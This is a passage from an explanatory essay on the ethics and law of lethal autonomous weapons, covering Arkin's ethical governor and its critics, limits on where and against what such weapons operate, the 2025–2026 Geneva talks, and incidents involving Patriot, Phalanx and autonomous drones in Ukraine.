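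He sees no reason in principle why these problems can't be solved, though he thinks solutions may be far off. The third premise is likewise best read as a claim about present technology that a good enough test could overturn. Supporters would need to measure how often a system recognizes surrender correctly, including when people fake it. Neither Arkin's team nor the designers of the later legal models reported such a measurement.

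### Applying the law to known facts

Even complete facts might not be enough, because legal rules are hard to apply. Schieman cites a provision of the first Additional Protocol that requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. A strict reading of "reasonable" would forbid many attacks that a loose reading allows. Some rules also make sense only alongside others. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", but only later documents show that this has come to mean a ban on assassination.

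Rules can also conflict. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles marked with a red cross or red crescent. Schieman writes that rules of engagement in counterinsurgencies have often allowed troops to fire on unmarked vehicles even when they seemed to be helping the wounded, partly because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. Firing on them may be legal, but it seems to defeat the purpose of protecting medical vehicles.

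Commanders and lawyers can resolve such conflicts before a mission and write the result as a constraint, much as they already write rules of engagement for soldiers, so the governor does not have to resolve them itself. This works well for conflicts they foresee. When an unforeseen conflict arises, a soldier can ask what the rule is for, but the governor has only the rule's logical form. Schieman makes the related point that soldiers who break the law can usually understand what it requires of them.

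In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, Andreas Matthias objects to the whole idea of an ethical governor and considers the comparison with a steam engine's governor dangerously misleading. One reason is that an army writes its governor's constraints but may gain from an attack they would block, whereas the owner of a steam engine gains nothing when the engine runs too fast.

Matthias also accuses Arkin of confusing laws, the rules of just war, orders and moral rules, which can conflict. The law may permit a soldier to kill an enemy cook in his sleep, and orders may require it, but the soldier may still think it wrong and refuse. Matthias argues that conscience and dissent are central to morality, and that a device that corrects deviations from a reference action leaves them out. He adds that engineers would settle moral questions without public scrutiny or democratic control.

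Much of this criticism would be weaker if Arkin had called his invention a legal constraint checker. The conflict of interest would remain, though, and the weapon would still have no conscience. An army that replaced its soldiers with such weapons would lose the people who sometimes refuse lawful but cruel orders.

### A mathematical limit

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) offers a proof that a computer cannot always make the right choice, even when it has all the facts. The proof starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can answer this correctly in every case.

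Suppose a program H could determine whether any program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own code. If it does, D runs forever, and if it doesn't, D stops. When given its own code, D therefore stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

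Englert and his colleagues then imagine a robot guarding an engineer with a criminal past. She has written software for a railway switch and hands over all the code. The robot must keep her in custody if any input could make the software send a train toward workers on the track, and release her otherwise. The code therefore determines which choice is clearly right.

A programmer could write software that, for an input of length n, runs the first n steps of some other program and sends a train toward workers if that program has stopped by then. A dangerous input exists only if the other program eventually stops. A robot that always judged such software correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. In a military version of this scenario, drones land on self-driving vehicles, inspect their software and use deadly force if it is malicious.

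Englert and colleagues' proof is correct, but it concerns predicting what any possible software might do, which most decisions to fire do not require. Arkin's firing rule combines a fixed number of true-or-false statements and always produces an answer. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that their cases may be rare and artificial, and they make no claim about how well a human would do.

Designers can also still choose which kind of error the machine makes, despite the theorem. A drone could run a vehicle's software on one input after another and attack only if it found an input that caused a crash. It would never attack a vehicle with harmless software, but it could never confirm that the software was harmless, and it might discover a real danger too late.

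Englert and his colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. This is compatible with the theorem, because checking a supplied proof is far easier than judging an arbitrary program without one. They also worry that a government could misuse the theorem to excuse a war crime as a provably unavoidable error.

### What a check can do without perceiving

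Supporters can accept that the governor perceives nothing and still want it in the weapon. Sharkey's thermostat keeps the residents warm without knowing anything about hypothermia. A governor can likewise stop an attack outside the mission boundary or beside a mapped hospital, as reliably at the end of a long mission as at the start.

Suppose a weapon system generates 1,000 proposed attacks, 20 of them unlawful, and in eight of those 20 cases the situation model contains the fact that should stop the attack. The governor blocks those eight, so 12 unlawful attacks go ahead instead of 20. That benefit depends on how people respond. If commanders trusted the governor enough to order twice as many attacks, 24 unlawful ones would go ahead, which is more than the original 20 without a governor.

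This reply shows that a governor can make an autonomous weapon safer than it would be without one, but it doesn't answer the critics' question of whether a governor makes the weapon trustworthy.

### The comparison with soldiers

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Ronald Arkin proposes that robots should follow the law of war better than human soldiers do, though he does not claim they will be perfect. He describes his prototype as "baby-steps" toward that goal. He lists recognizing targets and recognizing people who are out of the fight as unsolved problems, and he expects success first in narrow situations in wars between states.

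People also have trouble noticing what is relevant. Dennett points out that even very intelligent people overlook flaws in their plans that seem obvious afterward. Arkin describes "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that the airliner was descending toward them, but the ship's recorded data showed that it was climbing. Software that read the altitude directly would not have made that particular mistake.

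The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry summarizes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's answer to a similar appeal to human error. Human limitations may excuse a machine for considering only some of the facts, but its designers still have to work out which ones to include. Arkin could respond that designers don't need a theory of relevance if the robot performs better than soldiers.

Any comparison of soldiers' results with a program's must account for how errors are distributed. If each soldier has an independent 1% chance of misreading a certain kind of scene, soldiers will misread about ten of 1,000 such scenes. A thousand copies of one program might read every scene correctly, or an enemy might find a disguise that fools nearly all of them. One update could then correct every copy, but an army has no equivalent way to correct all its soldiers.

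Soldiers can also use software that combines sensor feeds, as Ramos suggests, so a fair trial would compare an autonomous weapon with soldiers who have the same sensors and software. Sharkey adds that the proper response to soldiers who commit crimes is better training, monitoring and accountability.

Arkin's reply also changes the question from whether the machine has the understanding it needs to whether it harms fewer civilians. That is arguably the better question for anyone who cares mainly about civilian deaths. Arkin reports no fair trial that favored the weapon, but such a result would make the case against using it much weaker, even if all four premises were true.

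### Making missing evidence block an attack

Designers can answer part of the objection by writing rules that block an attack when a required fact is missing, such as the result of a recent search for hospitals. A weapon is then much less likely to act rashly because it lacks a fact that someone thought to require.

It also takes advantage of the fact that the people near a target are usually unharmed when a weapon holds fire, whereas Dennett's robots lose the battery when they hesitate. But Briggs notes that a weapon could fail to defend against an attack if it spent its time computing every way an operator might trick it.

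The cost rises with the number of required facts. If a rule requires 20 confirmations, and each is available 95% of the time independently of the others, the weapon can carry out only about 36% of the lawful attacks it encounters:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

With 50 confirmations the figure falls to about 8%. In a complicated place, the weapon would hold fire most of the time for lack of evidence. The first half of Klincewicz's dilemma has the same result, but for lack of computing time. The rules can require confirmation only of facts that someone has thought of, and they don't guard against false evidence, such as the claim that the red tower is green.

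### Learning what is relevant

The frame problem arose for systems that store facts as sentences and reason about them with logic. Training a neural network adjusts how strongly each part of the input affects the output, so the network does not go through a list of sentences to decide which ones matter. Klincewicz mentions networks that work by association but does not explicitly consider solutions based on machine learning, so his dilemma does not rule out this approach.

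Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested whether language models could pick out relevant facts. The models received ten facts about a city, including an apartment building that might collapse, a broken-down car and free ice cream at a shopping mall, and had to say which ones affected the route to the library. They then had to revise the route because of a closed path and a further trip by train. Several commercial models scored consistently high, while the small open models' results varied. The test was small and Oka designed the scoring criteria, but the best models available now are much stronger than the ones tested.

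The general claim that computers must examine everything to find what matters is therefore no longer convincing. Language models still make related mistakes. *ProRAC* (2025), a study of how language models reason about actions, sorted their errors into types that match old problems in AI. Models failed to track what an action leaves unchanged, missed its indirect effects, or overlooked conditions it required. R1 made the second kind of mistake when it failed to infer that the bomb would move with the wagon. A weapon would make the same kind of mistake if it did not account for the fuel tank beside the truck it was about to hit.

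Oka's test also supplied every fact in words, whereas a drone would have to detect that the building was close to collapse. Learned systems strongly challenge the claim that people must list every relevant fact in advance, but they still have to perceive those facts.

Autonomous weapons might also apply the law without explicit rules. *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009) uses the frame problem to support the view that general principles without exceptions cannot fully capture morality, and that people master morality without such principles. Perhaps a machine could similarly learn lawful conduct from examples. Schieman has some sympathy for this idea, because civilians would benefit from weapons that complied with the law, however they did it. But he worries that a system trained on examples would learn only something close to the ban on targeting civilians,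 with exceptions nobody could see.

Testing can limit this risk but cannot remove it. If a system made no errors in 3,000 independent test scenes, a standard estimate would put its true error rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. An error rate of 0.1% would still allow ten wrongful attacks in 10,000, and the estimate applies only to scenes like those in the test.

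## Limiting where, when and against what the weapon may operate

Most objections to the governor are weaker if commanders send the weapon only to places where few facts matter. A gun that guards a ship in open water does not need to recognize a funeral, and a missile that may attack only tanks does not need to identify a man with a shovel as a farmer. Supporters of autonomous weapons can therefore answer critics by restricting where the weapon may operate, for how long and against what, instead of improving its ability to interpret its surroundings. People set these limits in advance, and the software has to stay within them.

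### Bounded morality

Arkin (2015) recommends autonomous weapons only for specialized missions, alongside soldiers who can override them. His three examples are guarding the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea, countersniper operations and room clearing. He calls this approach "bounded morality", meaning that a system meets moral standards only in the situations its designers built it for. He also prefers using the weapons in high-intensity wars between states rather than in counterinsurgencies, because they are then less likely to encounter civilians.

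The DMZ is a strip about four kilometers wide that is closed to nearly everyone. A person crossing it at night is much more likely to be an intruder than a person on a city street is, so restricting the weapon to the DMZ raises the base rate of intruders, on which the weapon's certainty depends. But North Korean soldiers sometimes cross to defect, as one did in August 2024, and a sentry gun would have to recognize that they were surrendering. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, cites reports that some South Korean systems can call out warnings and recognize several signs of surrender.

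In countersniper work, microphones can trace a shot to its source. The sniper has shown by shooting that he is a lawful target, so the weapon does not have to infer whose side he is on. It still has to determine who else is in the building. When a 2017 strike in Mosul targeted two snipers, more than 100 civilians died with them.

Limiting where and when a weapon may operate helps least in room clearing, where soldiers secure a building one room at a time. The area is tiny and the mission may last only minutes, but the weapon would still have to make the hardest judgments in the law. Behind a door there could be a gunman, a family or a wounded man, and it would have a second or two to tell them apart.

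Arkin supported a moratorium on deploying autonomous weapons until robots could protect civilians better than soldiers do, and he would accept a ban if that proved impossible.

### The legal argument for confinement

Wood supports the reply on legal grounds, arguing that the duty of distinction applies to attacks, so a weapon that cannot recognize civilians may still be lawful where its user has good reason to expect none. A bomb cannot recognize anyone either, and the law leaves the choice of where to drop it to the person using it.

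In a war between regular armies, much of the fighting aims to destroy equipment, and a weapon can distinguish a tank from other objects mostly by its shape, sound or radar signature. The weapon's mistakes are then fairly predictable. For example, one that detects tanks by the sound of heavy engines may attack a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from construction sites, or accept the risk if destroying the tanks matters enough. Where fighters wear no uniforms, Wood suggests that the weapon treat each person as a civilian until that person points a gun at friendly forces or at people the law protects. It would miss lookouts and people burying bombs, but these errors mostly endanger soldiers.

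Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians in the building. Its military value would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would recognize uniforms well and weapons less well, and might shoot three to five civilians because it mistook a broom for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. Wood considers the drone lawful because the commander is attacking the headquarters with either weapon and expects the drone to kill fewer civilians.

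A critic can object that the law forbids making civilians the object of an attack, and that the drone aims at the janitor while the bomb kills him only because he is nearby. Wood replies that a drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense. It carries out a process that a person started, so only that person's choice can break the law. Either way, the drone in the example spares at least some of the people the bomb would kill.

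The example works because the commander knows how many civilians are inside and how often the drone mistakes a broom for a rifle. If either number is wrong, the comparison is wrong too. When a weapon is confined, the people who plan the mission must understand much of what the weapon would otherwise have to. They have more time and better sources than the weapon, but they have to judge the situation before it happens.

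### What the limits can enforce

Software can enforce some limits reliably. It can keep a weapon inside a geographic box by comparing the weapon's position with stored coordinates, enforce a time limit with only a clock, and limit the number of attacks with a counter. Wood points out that a weapon limited to one attack cannot go on to kill the people it wounded in that attack, so this limit can partly replace the ability to recognize a wounded soldier.

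A box has to allow for the weapon's effects. Suppose planners have checked that a square one kilometer on each side is free of civilians, and the weapon can injure people 50 meters from the impact. An attack at the edge could hurt someone outside the square. To prevent this, planners have to shrink the area in which targets may be attacked by 50 meters on every side:

0.9 km × 0.9 km = 0.81 km²

This costs them 19% of the area, before any allowance for errors in navigation.

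A limit on target types is less certain because it relies on a classifier. It is most useful when the permitted objects look like nothing else nearby. Human supervision is less certain still, because the supervisor needs a working radio link, enough information to notice a mistake and enough time to stop it.

None of these limits directly measures what planners care about, which is usually whether civilians are present. Suppose planners find an empty area and estimate that civilians enter it at random, at an average rate of 0.02 per hour, or one every 50 hours. The chance that at least one enters within t hours is:

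1 − e^(−0.02t)

| Time in operation | Chance that at least one civilian enters |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2% |
| 10 hours | 18% |
| 24 hours | 38% |
| 72 hours | 76% |

To keep the chance of a civilian entering below 5%, planners would have to switch the weapon off after about two and a half hours. Across 100 one-hour missions, the chance that a civilian enters during at least one is about 86%. Not everyone who enters will be hurt, but their safety then depends on the weapon's ability to recognize a civilian, which confinement was supposed to make unnecessary.

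The rate of 0.02 is an estimate for the area that someone made before the mission. If fighting closes a road and families start walking through the area instead, the rate might rise to 0.2. The chance of an entry within one hour would then be 18%, the same as for ten hours at the old rate. The weapon would still stay inside its box and switch off on time, but those limits would be based on an outdated rate, much as a database entry for a building becomes outdated when the building changes hands.

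### Limits in US policy and the Geneva talks

The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a time frame and area that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get further instructions. The directive sets no maximum time or area. Most autonomous weapons need senior-level review, but the directive exempts some supervised ones, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks by missiles and other incoming objects.

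Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended narrower limits, restricting autonomous weapons to situations without civilians and requiring a human supervisor who can step in and switch the weapon off. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. Such a ban would rule out all three of Arkin's missions.

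The ICRC would limit attacks on objects to those that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. A bus that carries troops in the morning is a military objective because of its use, and it may be full of commuters by the afternoon, while a tank is military however it is being used. The rule therefore favors facts that sensors can detect and that do not change quickly. However, it does not account for what is around the target. A military radar is military by nature even on the roof of a school, so the rule must be combined with a limit on where the weapon may operate.

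The working paper contributed to talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, had been drafting elements of a possible agreement since 2024. Its draft *Rolling text* of December 18, 2025, listed measures that states "should" take.

| Limit | US directive (2023) | ICRC | GGE on LAWS draft (December 2025) |
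|---|---|---|---|
| Area | As the commander and operator intended | Required, with no set maximum | A defined perimeter |
| Time | As the commander and operator intended | Required, with no set maximum | A limit on duration |
| Targets | No general restriction | Only objects that are military by nature, never people | "Military objects" |
| Number of attacks | No specific limit | Wants a limit | A limit on attacks without human intervention |
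| Stopping | Stop or get instructions if the weapon cannot keep to its limits | A person can intervene and switch it off | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or a similar mechanism |

All three let the user set the size of the operating area and the length of the mission, so a "defined perimeter" could enclose a hilltop or a province.

The group was still disputing the wording in its last week. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, shows the ICRC asking delegates to restore a limit on the number of attacks and the restriction to objects that are military by nature. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. Canada, by contrast, did not regard the measures as existing obligations or as a list that states must follow in full. Singapore objected to a proposal that people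 should be able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation, because an air defense system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, which is too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully.

Singapore's example of ship defense suggests that a weapon can be hard to supervise closely even in a confined setting. The setting is among the easiest for a machine to understand, but also among the hardest for a person to supervise. Israel argued that people can exercise judgment beforehand, through the weapon's design, its settings and the planning of the mission. Under that approach, human control depends almost entirely on the limits set in advance.

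The experts adopted their report on September 4, 2026. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Shortly before the adoption, in a session transcribed by the United Nations, the chair told delegates that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people choose only the category of target, as it does under the US directive. Limiting the types of target makes the weapon's task easier, but the weapon still meets the definition.

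The definition also covers loose networks in which the components that find a target and those that attack it can change during an operation. These networks are harder to confine because a box programmed into one drone would not stop it from reporting a target just outside the boundary to another drone with a different box. The limits would have to apply to the whole network.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

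Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the adopted report understated the group's progress but gave states enough to start negotiating a treaty. The decision on whether to start negotiations fell to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on November 21.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an "international instrument", and that states will decide only afterward whether it is binding. The conference did not authorize treaty negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so a few states could prevent a stronger decision. JURIST names the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which raised procedural objections and considers existing law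 sufficient. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes the outcome to Russia alone. Turkey had also told the experts in September that their work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

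For at least two more years, how strictly a state limits its autonomous weapons will depend mostly on its own policy and its reading of the general law of war.

### Ship guns and the Patriot

The guns that defend warships are the best evidence for limiting where a weapon may operate and against what. The American Phalanx, in service since 1980, uses radar to find objects approaching the ship at high speed, so it does not need to recognize hospitals or surrender. In January 2024, a Phalanx on the USS Gravely destroyed a missile launched from Yemen when the missile was about a mile away.

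Even these guns have hit friendly ships and aircraft. During the Gulf War in 1991, the gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile, and several rounds hit the Missouri. In a 1996 exercise, the gun on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American plane that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had ordered the gun to fire before the plane had left the area in which the gun could engage it.

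The Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, worked under similar limits during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It defended particular areas, fired only at airborne objects that matched a profile, and had a human crew. In less than two weeks, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On March 23, a battery classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as a radar-homing missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The British inquiry found that the battery's profile for such missiles was too broad, because it covered missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have. The jet's identification signal had probably failed as well. On April 2, a battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

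The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 allied flights during the campaign and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very rare error becomes likely. If the system had misclassified one flight in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms:

41,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 4

Nearly a third of its 13 alarms would then have been false. The board noted that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The designers had prepared for many missiles and few friendly planes, but in 2003 there were few missiles and many friendly planes. The limits on place and target type held in both shootdowns, but the assumption about who would be flying there was wrong.

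The sea and sky are simpler environments than a city, but civilians travel through them too. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner carrying civilians over water. These environments are simpler only if one knows whose ships and aircraft are passing through.

### Two drone attacks in Ukraine

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes what were probably the first killings by fully autonomous drones. Citing New Scientist, the article says they took place about two years earlier in a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, where a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers. In June 2026, Ars Technica called the operation a one-time test. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." He said that people had selected the area and AI had identified the targets within it.

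The claim that software chose the targets thus appears to come from a manufacturer, who has a reason to advertise what his drones can do. If it is correct, distinction depended mostly on the box. A person picked a field at the front where only soldiers were likely to be, so the drones had little left to tell apart. This is close to what supporters of confinement propose, and the attack may well have been lawful.

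A field with no civilians in it can still contain people the law protects, such as medics, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender. Wood notes that a weapon that guaranteed the death of every enemy fighter would be unlawful, because armies may not fight on the basis that nobody will survive. Kokhanovskyy's remark may only be a boast, and shelling the same field could also kill everyone there. But a weapon that works as he described would spare surrendering soldiers only if they were outside the field.

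In the other attack, in July 2026, a Russian drone with experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who cites The New York Times. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Forensic analysis indicated that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercial Nvidia chip.

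The evidence of autonomy is stronger here than for Bakhmut because it comes from an examination of the drone rather than from its maker. The target, propane tanks, was also about as narrow as a limit can make it. On this account, the drone crashed on the way and did not mistake people for propane tanks, so restricting what it could attack could not have saved the people along its route. Planners would have needed to limit where it could fly, but a drone can hardly reach a gas station in a city without passing over buildings. The ICRC's rule would probably have excluded the target altogether, because propane tanks are military objectives only if an army uses them or plans to.

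### When the limits come under pressure

Jamming is one of the main reasons to make a drone autonomous, because a drone that needs no radio link can keep flying after the enemy has blocked its signals. But nobody can supervise it from then on, and its operators may never learn what it detected or hit. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that people can then be judged only by the decisions made before launch. Jamming can also disrupt satellite navigation, so a drone may have to estimate from its camera whether it is still inside its permitted area. Jamming therefore weakens both human supervision and geographic limits, which are meant to make autonomy safe.

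Commanders can also loosen limits deliberately, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender's threshold and American officials did with their cut-offs for civilian deaths. They could just as easily enlarge the box a weapon is confined to. Wood accepts some loosening in principle, because failure in a critical battle could have such serious consequences that the law would permit a very limited weapon despite its risks. Wood gives the example of the Allies' need to capture a bridge over the Rhine intact in 1945. A state that applied this reasoning would relax its limits in the battles it most feared losing. A fixed ban, such as the one the ICRC wants on targeting people, leaves less room for such exceptions but also forbids uses in which a drone might harm fewer people than a bomb.

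Confinement also weakens Arkin's original case. The soldiers in the 2006 survey he relied on were fighting insurgents among the population of Iraq, and he now recommends keeping autonomous weapons out of such wars. Civilians also die in wars between states, and Arkin suggests that a cruise missile could save some of them by recognizing when not to strike. But the governor was supposed to improve on the soldier who fires in anger at a family in a village, and that soldier is mostly fighting in places where the weapon would not be allowed.

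The governor also has less to do where the limits work. In an empty stretch of sea, it mainly compares positions and checks the time, which a much simpler device could do. Its rules about hospitals, landmarks and surrender become useful where people live, but applying them there requires facts that the limits were meant to make unnecessary.
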